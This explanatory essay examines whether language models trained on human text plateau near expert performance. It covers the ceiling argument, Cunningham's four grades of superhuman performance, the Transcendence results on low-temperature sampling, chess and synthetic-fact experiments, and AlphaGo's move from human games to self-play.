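# Do language models plateau near expert human performance? The evidence

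## The question and what would count as a ceiling

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, including books, websites, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The AI researcher Samuel Bowman reports in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, could not generally write coherent text, and that five years later GPT-4 outscored qualified people on many graduate and professional exams. Since the models learn from human writing, one might expect them to level off at about the standard of the best human writers, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

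The human-expert ceiling is the claimed limit at which a model trained on human data stops improving because the data contain nothing better than expert work. If a model's scores level off near expert performance only because the test has no harder questions, the plateau is not evidence of such a ceiling, since the training data did not cause it.

### How developers train the models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the word the author actually wrote would have received a slightly higher probability. Bowman compares the task to autocomplete. Nothing in it checks whether the text is true or good, so the model is trained to predict a physicist's explanation and a crank's rebuttal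 in the same way.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. To write an answer, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In training, the penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. Pretraining lowers the average penalty. A model with the lowest achievable average would be a perfect predictor of human text, which is why people suspect a ceiling.

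Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely. The check might compare a final number with the known solution, run code against tests, or feed a proof to software that accepts only valid steps. People still choose the tasks and write the checks, but they don't have to supply example solutions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) report that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

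Current frontier models, the most capable available, go through both stages. The economist Tom Cunningham wrote in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (February 2026) that training against a source of ground truth had become much more popular over the previous eighteen months. Frontier models' results therefore don't test imitation alone. If a recent model proves a new theorem, someone who believes in the ceiling can attribute the proof to training against a proof checker. Even if frontier models surpass experts, models trained only by imitation might not have done so.

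### The ceiling argument, and who holds it

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A model learns to reproduce what people write.
2. The best human writing on any subject is expert writing.
3. A perfect reproduction of expert writing is as good as an expert's work and no better.
4. So the model stops improving at about the level of an expert.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, hold a hedged version of this view. They grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but write that imitation in isolation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Their main reason is that new theorems and technologies lie outside what people currently understand, so no existing text contains them. In their thought experiment, a system trained on the reasoning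 and expert answers of 5,000 years ago may treat a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago may think like Newton. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments. The thought experiment seems right about what an imitator would inherit, but it leaves open whether an imitator could find patterns in an era's records that the people who wrote them had missed. Critics of the argument mostly focus on this question.

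Sutton has since made stronger claims. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models mimic people and have no goal, so they have no standard for judging whether one thing is better to say than another. When Patel objected that a model had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it is closer to computation, and there the model does have a goal, which is to find the proof. He said a system has to learn about the empirical world from consequences. In July 2026 he told a conference in China that the transfer of knowledge from people to machines had reached its limit, according to 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父*, for the business outlet Yicai. The 2025 essay had said only that the limit was approaching in key domains.

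Even so, Sutton's criticism doesn't apply to all language models. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variants, testing them and keeping the ones that work, and says that pure generative AI lacks the testing. He exempts systems that have it, and names AlphaProof and Claude Code as capable of true discovery. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool and has a language model at its core. Sutton also has a stake in the alternative. He appears on *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, as co-founder of Oak Lab, which wants to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

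Bowman argues in one of his eight sections that human performance is not an upper bound. He writes that models can "at least potentially" outperform people on many tasks, for two reasons. They train on far more text than anyone could read, which gives them more to memorise and combine. Many are also trained with reinforcement learning, which teaches them to give answers that people find helpful without anyone having to demonstrate such an answer.

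Bowman gave his second reason in 2023, and the reinforcement learning he had in mind used human ratings, with no automatic check. Silver and Sutton think such ratings usually impose a ceiling of their own, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would accept a report from someone who had eaten a cake, but they regard an expert's opinion of the recipe as only a prediction of how the cake will turn out. Both sides could be right. People can often recognise a good joke or a clear summary that they could not have written, so training on ratings can plausibly take a model beyond what its raters can produce, though it is harder to see how it would take a model beyond what they can recognise.

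Whether AI can create new knowledge is a related dispute, but novelty is a poor test of a ceiling. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that AI only fills in the blanks between existing facts, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says*. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, the blogger Andy Masley (2025) defines knowledge as justified true belief and argues that AI can give him one that nobody has had before. He is surely correct on that definition, but a pocket calculator multiplying two random twenty-digit numbers would meet it too. A better test is whether the answer improves on the one an expert would have given, though "better than an expert" has several meanings.

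### Four grades of better than human

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, separates four. Take a set of questions with known true answers, a group of people and a model, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. The model is superhuman in the

- weak sense if its error is no larger than the average person's error;
- medium sense if its error is no larger than that of the group's averaged answer;
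- strong sense if its error is no larger than that of the best single person;
- super-strong sense if its error is no larger than that of an imaginary person who gives, on each separate question, the best answer that anyone in the group gave.

The strong and super-strong senses are easy to confuse because they differ only in whether the minimum over people is taken after or before averaging over questions. Let a be the true answer, m the model's answer and hᵢ person i's answer, and let E denote the average over questions. The strong sense requires E[(a − m)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(a − hᵢ)²], so the model is compared with the person who has the lowest average error on the whole test. The super-strong sense requires E[(a − m)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²], where the comparison uses the most accurate person on each question, who may change from one question to the next.

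An invented example shows how the verdicts can differ. Three people and a model each estimate three quantities, all with a true value of 100. The last column adds up each estimator's distances from 100.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 104 | 96 | 110 | 18 |
| Person B | 90 | 119 | 99 | 30 |
| Person C | 118 | 97 | 88 | 33 |
| Averaged answer | 104 | 104 | 99 | 9 |
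| Best answer to each question | 104 | 97 | 99 | 8 |
| Model | 105 | 105 | 95 | 15 |

The average person is off by 27 in total, and the best person, A, is off by 18. The model is off by 15, so it beats every individual, but it does worse than the average of the three people's answers and worse than the best human answer to each question. Squaring the distances, as Cunningham does, doesn't change any of these four results. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the AI beat all the experts or that it did worse than their combined answers.

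The averaged answer does so well here because the three people err in opposite directions, so their mistakes cancel. If all three had guessed too high on everything, their mistakes would not have cancelled, and person A alone would have beaten the average. This is why Cunningham says that either the medium or the strong sense can be the harder one to meet.

The super-strong sense is the one that matters for the ceiling argument. On an exam that mixes law, medicine and chemistry, a model that answers the legal questions like a good lawyer and the medical ones like a good doctor will outscore every lawyer and doctor who sits it, even if the right specialist would have given each of the same answers. Such a model would be impressive and useful, but its score is compatible with the ceiling. Cunningham's 2026 essay makes the same distinction between "knowledge-sharing" models, which match the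 best person at each task, and "knowledge-creating" models, which surpass that person. By his account, models that learn from human judgment rarely surpass the best person.

The super-strong sense is also the hardest to apply fairly, because the imaginary person's answers are chosen with hindsight. If twenty people guess at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 99.7%. A composite of their best answers would therefore get almost everything right, and a model's failure to match it would be little evidence of a ceiling. The make-up of the group also matters under all four senses. "The best single person" might mean the best of five students who signed up, or the best in the world.

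### Rival explanations of a plateau

If a model's scores flatten near expert level, human data is one of several possible causes, and more than one can contribute to the same result.

- Human data. The model has absorbed what expert writing can teach it, and there is nothing better to learn from. This is the ceiling proper. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, argues on the Sequoia Capital podcast that artificially generated data offer no escape, since human experts still have to decide which of it is good.
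- Missing feedback. On many tasks no automatic check exists, so training has nothing reliable to tell a better attempt from a worse one. On this account the same model would carry on improving if somebody could build the check.
- Perception. The model misreads a chart, a scan or a computer screen, and then reasons perfectly well from the wrong starting point.
- Memory over long tasks. A model can take in only so much text at once, and Silver and Sutton point out that little or nothing usually carries over from one conversation to the next. A human professional remembers last month's mistake. Sutton's complaint about current assistants is that their weights never change while people use them.
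- The harness, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Cunningham quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 on speeding up a kernel, a small, heavily used piece of code. The model's best result was a 190-fold speedup in the company's standard set-up and 427-fold in an experimental one.
- A faulty test. The answer key may contain mistakes, or treat human opinion as the truth and so mark a better answer wrong. The scale may also simply end. In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, plotted scores on MMLU, a widely used exam, and found large jumps up to GPT-4 and a small one after it. He took this as a sign of a slowdown, while conceding that nobody can go from 85 to 115 on a test with a maximum of 100. So he also looked at the *New York Times* word puzzle Connections,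 where he guessed that bright people score 90% or more and the models of the day were nowhere near. The gains after GPT-4 were modest there as well, which would make it a plateau well below human level.

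## Theory: how a model trained on human text could outdo its authors

The ceiling argument assumes that a perfect copy of expert writing is only as good as the expert's work. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this assumption. It also proves that a model can outperform the experts it learned from if it favours its most likely answers over the full range of what people write, which only requires lowering one setting, the sampling temperature.

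### Why a faithful imitator cannot beat its best source

Suppose k people answer questions. Zhang and colleagues call them experts, but the word covers anyone whose answers are in the training data, including the weak players in their chess experiments. Person i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x), since the same person may answer differently on different days. For each question in the training data, one of the k people, picked at random, supplies the answer. The data as a whole then follow the mixture, which is the plain average of everybody's probabilities:

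f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If one person always names Bern as the capital of Switzerland, and another, who answers equally often, names Bern half the time and Zurich the other half, then 75% of their combined answers are Bern. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the best prediction for these data is 75% Bern and 25% Zurich. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model learns those probabilities.

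The theory also needs a reward r(x, y), a number for the quality of answer y to question x. In the simplest case it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let R(f) be the average reward of f over a set of test questions. Transcendence means that the model's average reward is higher than the best single person's:

R(model) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is Cunningham's strong sense of superhuman, with reward in place of squared error.

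According to Proposition 1, a model that samples its answers from the mixture never achieves transcendence. The proof takes one line, because reward is linear in the probabilities:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A model that imitates a group of people by drawing from the mixture of their answers scores the same, on average, as a person picked from the group at random. If three people score 50%, 60% and 70%, the imitator scores 60%. This ceiling is lower than the one people usually argue for, since the imitator ties with the best person only if everyone is equally good.

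### Turning down the temperature

The sampling temperature, τ, controls how strongly sampling favors a model's most likely outputs. The software normally raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of one changes nothing. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 0.1 makes them about 98% and 2%. Close to zero, the model gives the most likely answer every time. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.) Always choosing the most likely answer under the mixture amounts to holding a vote, because that answer has the most total support among the people in the data.

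By Proposition 2, the model scores higher on average than the best single person at every temperature below some threshold if and only if the winner of the vote also scores higher on average than that person. Whether this happens depends on how people's mistakes are distributed.

In a hypothetical example, many equally good chess players each choose a move in the same 100 positions. In 90 of them, each player finds the best move 60% of the time. The other 10 are traps, where each player picks the same wrong move 70% of the time and the best move the other 30%.

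| | 90 ordinary positions | 10 traps | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player | 54 | 3 | 57 |
| Faithful imitator | 54 | 3 | 57 |
| Model that always takes the likeliest move | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The voting model beats every player by 33 points, although it learned everything from them. But it can't score above 90 because of the traps, and adding a million players with the same habits wouldn't raise that limit. It does worse on the traps than the players, who get 3 out of 10 right.

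Users can't detect this from the model's probabilities. It puts 60% on the moves it gets right and 70% on the moves it gets wrong, so a user who read those figures as confidence would trust the wrong moves more. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues more generally that the share of people who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. For example, if mistakes are independent, a slim majority among a great many judges is almost certainly right. Mistakes are independent only in some domains.

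Transcendence can occur even when the training data come from one person. In Proposition 3, a single person answers at random a fixed fraction of the time and perfectly otherwise. The random answers are spread over all the options, so the correct answer is still the most common one, and a low-temperature model trained on that person alone avoids the mistakes.

Proposition 4 deals with specialists who are each perfect in one area and guess at random everywhere else. Suppose there are ten of them, the test covers their ten areas equally, and every question has 20 possible answers. Each specialist gets 14.5% right, counting lucky guesses. On any one question, the nine guessers together contribute 4.5% of the mixture to every possible answer, and the specialist who knows the answer adds another 10% to the correct one. The correct answer therefore has a probability of 14.5%, compared with 4.5%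 for each wrong answer, so the low-temperature model chooses it on every question and scores 100%. This works only because the nine guessers don't favour the same wrong answer.

The winning answer need not be anyone's first choice. Suppose one player gives a bad move 55% and the best move 45%, and another player gives the same percentages to a different bad move and the best move. An equal mixture of the two gives the best move 45% and each bad move 27.5%. But both players were already considering the best move. Zhang and colleagues say clearly that they have shown only the removal of errors, which is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

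### Where real text departs from the proofs

The propositions assume an idealised learner that has unlimited data and can represent any function. They also assume three conditions, none of which real text meets: every person answers every kind of question, each person supplies an equal share of the answers, and any test question could have come up in training.

Most questions appear in the training data once or never in the exact form a user will type. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for chess, where the data are very unlikely to include every position after about move 15. A model therefore has to pool answers across similar questions, and the propositions don't address how well it can do that.

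Differences in wording are another difficulty. If 60% of writers give the right answer, split evenly among three phrasings, and 40% give the same wrong answer in the same words, the most likely string of words is the wrong answer. This is largely not a problem in chess, because each move has a standard notation.

The propositions treat an answer as a single choice, but a model writes an essay one token at a time, so its mistakes can also compound. Cunningham mentions this well-known weakness of imitation. A small error leads the model into a situation that experts rarely get into, where it has few examples to copy, so it makes larger errors.

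Dropping the assumption of equal shares, however, can help the imitator, because people write more about what they know. This is one of the five ways Cunningham thinks an imitator could outdo the people it imitates.

### Five mechanisms

The first is noise, a variant of the voting effect. Cunningham averages numerical estimates, and the error of the average is never larger than the average error. A low-temperature language model instead returns the most common answer. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the truth is 100, the average is exactly right, which would meet even the super-strong standard. A model that picks the likelier of the two answers would say 90 or 110. The benefit of a crowd also varies a lot in practice. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds ample evidence that human crowds beat their average member but only some evidence that they beat their best, and it describes the advantage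 over a randomly chosen forecaster as often modest. The jump from 57 to 90 in the chess example depends heavily on the figures chosen.

Specialisation can let a model outscore its authors even at a temperature of one. Imagine a lawyer who gets 90% of legal questions right and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor with the reverse record. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 70%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a faithful imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. It beats both people without any vote, though it's still worse than the lawyer at law. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out because it assumes that everyone contributes equally on every subject.

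Interpolation means combining what different people know. Cunningham shows this with a small system of equations, and an invented farming example illustrates the same idea. Two farmers both know that a field with irrigation and fertiliser yields 15 tonnes. Farmer A has also seen a field with fertiliser alone yield 9, so A knows that irrigation adds 6. Farmer B has seen a field with irrigation alone yield 11, so B knows that fertiliser adds 4. Unless they share what they know, neither farmer can work out the yield of a field without irrigation or fertiliser. A model trained on both farmers' records can calculate it as 15 − 6 − 4 = 5 tonnes.

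The inference depends on the assumption that the two effects add up. If fertiliser does little on dry land, 5 tonnes is wrong, and neither farmer could tell from their own records. Cunningham wrote in 2023 that he hadn't yet found a crisp question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. His closest evidence was indirect. GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan although only about 0.02% of its training text was in Catalan, which suggests that it could answer questions in the language that no Catalan speaker could.

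A prior is a learner's expectation, before seeing the data, about which patterns are likely. A model whose priors differ from people's could find a regularity in their records that they had missed. Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about past eras left this possibility open. Cunningham imagines a model trained on old astronomical observations. Asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as the astronomers of the time would. But if the prompt is the start of an observation record dated 16 June, the best continuation is the planet's actual position, and a model that had picked up an unnoticed cycle could predict it correctly. This is possible because the training data contain observations as well as opinions. As a precedent, he cites the decades-old finding that simple regression models beat experts at clinical judgments based on a handful of cues. He knew of no clear case involving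 a language model.

Interpolation and priors both work better the simpler the world's underlying structure is. In his 2026 essay, Cunningham argues that thinking harder about existing data helps when a problem has a simple hidden structure, but that otherwise there is no substitute for collecting more. He believes many domains that looked hopelessly complicated have turned out to be simple. Still, no model can answer a question that depends on an unrecorded fact, however good its priors.

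The last mechanism, tacit knowledge, relies on people's ability to recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. A model learns to predict people's judgments, and a search then looks for the text or image with the highest predicted rating. Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which raters preferred summaries from a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time. He warns that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters were told to look for. The method also adds search to imitation, so the result isn't evidence against a ceiling on imitation alone.

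| Mechanism | Grades within reach | Could it yield knowledge that no person has? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Weak, medium and strong; super-strong only when averaging estimates | Rarely, since a vote returns an answer somebody already gave |
| Specialisation | Weak, medium and strong; can at best tie with super-strong | No |
| Interpolation | All four | Yes, if the relevant facts are spread across different people |
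| Priors | All four | Yes, if the records contain a pattern that nobody has noticed |
| Tacit knowledge | All four | It yields better texts and images more readily than new facts |

Each grade in the table is only a possibility. An imitator can also do worse than its sources, because people don't write down everything they have observed. In Cunningham's model, an imitator that has access to only part of a person's experience does worse than that person on questions outside the written record.

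### Errors shared by a whole profession

Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but a bacterium causes many of them. Taking the majority answer from the medical textbooks of 1975 would have given the wrong cause, just as the vote failed on the chess traps.

*Odds Law* (2026) contains a theorem on when shared errors make a majority vote fail. If common influences make the voters err together but never push their accuracy below one half, the vote still converges on the truth but needs more voters. If some situations push the whole group's accuracy below one half, the vote fails in those situations however many people join in. The paper also shows that when the correlation between voters is γ, n of them concentrate the vote only as sharply as n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters would, a number that can never exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand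 voters are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones, and a million to just under 10.

The legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives some idea of how much shared errors can hurt a majority vote, although its voters were language models. A majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often went to the shared mistake. Models that learn from much the same text probably share more errors than lawyers do, so I don't expect these numbers to carry over to a human profession.

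Training may filter out some errors before any vote takes place. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions the set-up could have generated, so a model that copied the frequencies in its training data would give the correct one a 50% share. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a 59.0% share. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

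The 59% result departs slightly from Proposition 1's idealised learner, because the model favoured the truth without any change of temperature. Apart from a single exception, it did so only when the mistakes had no pattern, and a profession's mistakes usually have one. The exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem. The correct solution got 55.6% in that case, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for it. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single-author preprint and the smaller models showed no preference for the truth even with random errors.

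The more promising way for a model to get past an error that human writers share is to learn from the observations they recorded. If the case reports of 1975 contained traces of the bacterium's role in ulcers, a model with suitable priors might have predicted the next case report better than a doctor could. It might still have answered "stress" when asked what causes ulcers, so someone would have had to think of asking it for a case report to see what it had learned.

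Researchers could test whether a model can outdo the people who wrote its training text by training it only on old text and checking its answers against later science. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the developers of a similar model, talkie, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

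A failure would currently prove little. TypewriterLM scores 43.3% on an easy set of school science questions, against 77.4% for a smaller modern model, so it may be too weak. A success would also be hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly identified the US president in 1936 despite a 1930 cutoff, so later text had leaked into its training. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* starts from a model of pre-1900 text but adds reinforcement learning on physics, so any discovery it made could not be credited to imitation alone.

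### When the most prolific writers are the least accurate

A faithful imitator can also do worse than its sources if they write mostly outside their specialities. If the lawyer and the doctor each wrote 80% of the text in the other's field, the imitator would score 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, below the 70% that each of them scores. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that with two sources, a faithful imitator can beat both only if, on average, the source that is more accurate on a question is also more likely to write about it.

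A lower temperature doesn't solve this, because each text gets a vote, so someone who posts the same claim a thousand times gets a thousand votes. Cunningham therefore expects poor answers on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most are sometimes the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, it listed them as if they were facts.

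The style of the text matters as well as its volume. Text carries clues about who wrote it, and a model predicts better by using them, so it will tend to continue a passage in the style of a medical journal as a doctor would. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models given conflicting claims followed the more formal and polished source. This helps where careful people write formally, but it also favours well-written text by people who are wrong.

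After pretraining, developers train models further on answers written by paid raters. Cunningham counts this as imitation too, with extra weight on what the raters write. He accepts that it raises scores on most benchmarks, but suspects that it makes a model less likely to use niche information that only an expert would have, because the raters he had in mind were not experts.

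## Controlled experiments with chess, Go and synthetic data

To find out whether a model has outperformed the people it learned from, researchers need to know how good those people were. Nobody knows this for the millions of people who wrote a language model's training text, but online chess players have ratings calculated from their results, and in a synthetic data set the experimenter decides what information each source contains.

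### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested their propositions about sampling temperature on chess models called ChessFormer. They started with about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess server, and trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. All three limits are far below master level.

Each model is a small language model with 50 million weights. It reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. Its input doesn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. During testing, it loses the game if it can't produce a legal move in five attempts.

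Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three difficulty levels with known Lichess ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays its most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first nearer 1450. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 450-point lead is expected to win about 93% of the available points, so the model capped at 1000 was far stronger than the best players in its data, even though it was not trained to win.

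Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-capped model had played at the low temperature. For every move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of one and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top five |
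|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.61% | 56.27% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% | 60.37% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% | 66.86% |

The average gain is only 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it exceeds 5. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and only one reply avoids a heavy loss. As the temperature falls, the model settles on that reply. Weak players make many different mistakes in such positions, so the right move can still be the most common choice. Avoiding one or two blunders can decide a game, so a small average gain can add up to hundreds of rating points. The model avoids some of the mistakes made by the players it learned from, but even at the lowest temperature it picks Stockfish's first choice less than 30% of the time.

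Why did the third model fail to pass its sources? Zhang and colleagues think its data were not diverse enough. In their terms, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. To check, they measured how varied the players' choices were in each data set. For a position with n legal moves, where players choose move y with probability f(y), the measure is

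H = −Σ f(y) log₂ f(y) / log₂ n

The measure is 0 if all players choose the same move and 1 if they choose evenly among all legal moves. As the researchers expected, its average was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The measure covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. It also doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared good moves, and stronger players presumably agree more often because they are right more often. Alternatively, a model this small that isn't shown the board may be unable to get much beyond 1500, whatever data it is trained on. Training the same model on games by players rated up to 2000 would help distinguish these explanations. If it also stalled at about 1500, the model would probably be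 the limit.

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with language models. They gave models with between 163 million and 7 billion weights a reading-comprehension test based on Wikipedia articles, and lower temperatures improved the scores. This supports the idea that a low temperature removes errors, but it can't show whether the models achieved transcendence, because nobody knows how the people who wrote their training text would have scored.

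### Three ways to pass a source in synthetic text

Abreu and colleagues, a team that includes three of the ChessFormer researchers, extended the work to language in 2025. They distinguish three ways in which an imitator can outdo its sources, which correspond closely to Cunningham's noise, specialisation and interpolation:

- Skill denoising: a vote removes the sources' independent mistakes.
- Skill selection: on each question, the model follows the sources who know the subject.
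- Skill generalization: the model combines facts from several sources into an answer that none of them knew.

Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real database of facts and had a language model replace every name with an invented one, so that no existing model could have learned the answers already. The resulting fictional world has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, whose head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. Each simulated expert believes some of the true facts and has false beliefs about others, such as where someone died, and writes short paragraphs based on these beliefs. The researchers trained a model on these paragraphs and then asked it to complete sentences like "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

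In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of one, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as Proposition 1 predicts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts hold the correct belief while the other 80 are spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer usually gets the most votes. This is close to the best possible case for voting, because the simulation draws each expert's errors independently.

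Skill selection is meant for subjects where non-specialists share the same misconceptions. To test it, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a reliability s between 0 and 1 in each area. An expert writes down a given fact with probability αs + (1 − α), so experts write about an area in proportion to their reliability there when α = 1, and write more about things they don't know as α falls. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, and accuracy rose as α increased from 0.8 to 1.

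With an α of 0.8, most of what experts write can still be false. Suppose each expert knows everything in 1% of the world and nothing about the rest. Experts write down every fact in their own area and make false claims about a fifth of what lies outside it. Because the outside is 99 times larger, about 20 out of every 21 statements they write are false. If the non-specialists all believed the same falsehoods, a faithful imitator would be right about 5% of the time, which is better than any one expert's 1%, but a low-temperature model would output the falsehood every time. In this example, high accuracy requires either experts who keep more strictly to their own subjects or mistakes that differ from one expert to the next.

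Skill generalization was harder. Each expert now knew one area and made no mistakes, and the test questions combined facts from two areas. For example, one expert might know where Glimmerhold died and another might know who governs that place, but neither could say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. To teach the model the format, the training text also included 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's area.

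A model with a billion weights got 34% of the cross-area questions right, compared with 20% for simple statistical shortcuts. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate entity, such as Galadron Abyss, before answering raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into skill selection, since each step is then a fact that some expert knew.

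The model could recall almost all the single facts, so it had nearly all the information it needed to score 100%. Abreu and colleagues offer a theoretical account of when a model will learn to combine facts. A learner that prefers simple rules can either memorise each two-step example or store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. Chaining becomes simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than some fixed amount. The training data had 80,000 two-step examples and roughly 54,500 single facts, so unless that amount is large, an ideal learner of this kind would have chained them. The actual model mostly didn't, at least when it had to answer in one go. An imitator can therefore interpolate, but how much this achieves depends heavily on whether the model can write out its intermediate steps.

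Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not capture skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had. Go programs have done this through self-play.

### Go: human games against self-play

Part of AlphaGo learned in a similar way to a language model, by predicting the next move in records of human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on 160,000 games from KGS, a Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, strong amateur ranks on that server. The network predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, up from 44.4% for the best earlier system.

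The network had a rating of 1,517 when it played from its predictions without looking ahead. In the same tournament, two programs ranked 6 dan on KGS scored 1,929 and 1,888, and one ranked 2 dan scored 1,298. A gap of 230 points corresponds to about one dan rank, so the network was between one and two ranks below the weakest players it had learned from. The comparison is rough, because different versions of the programs, with more thinking time, may have earned those KGS ranks.

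ChessFormer surpassed weak players, whereas this network learned from strong players and fell short of them, so neither is an example of pure imitation beating strong players. The network's shortfall alone doesn't establish that learning from human games limits playing strength. The network still imitated those players poorly, and Silver and colleagues found that small improvements in prediction brought large improvements in play.

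Silver's team then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting the weights to make moves from won games more likely. After a day, it won more than 80% of its games against the original. The original was still the better guide for AlphaGo's search through possible continuations, despite being the weaker player on its own. According to Silver and colleagues, this is probably because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Some of the gain from self-play may therefore resemble the effect of a lower temperature. The complete program, which combined imitation, self-play and search, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

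A later version did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in October 2017, write that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with random moves and improves by repeating a loop:

1. For each position, the network produces a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v.
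2. A search uses these to explore 1,600 continuations, and arrives at new move probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself using π, and the rules of Go determine the winner, z, recorded as +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p plus a small penalty on large weights.

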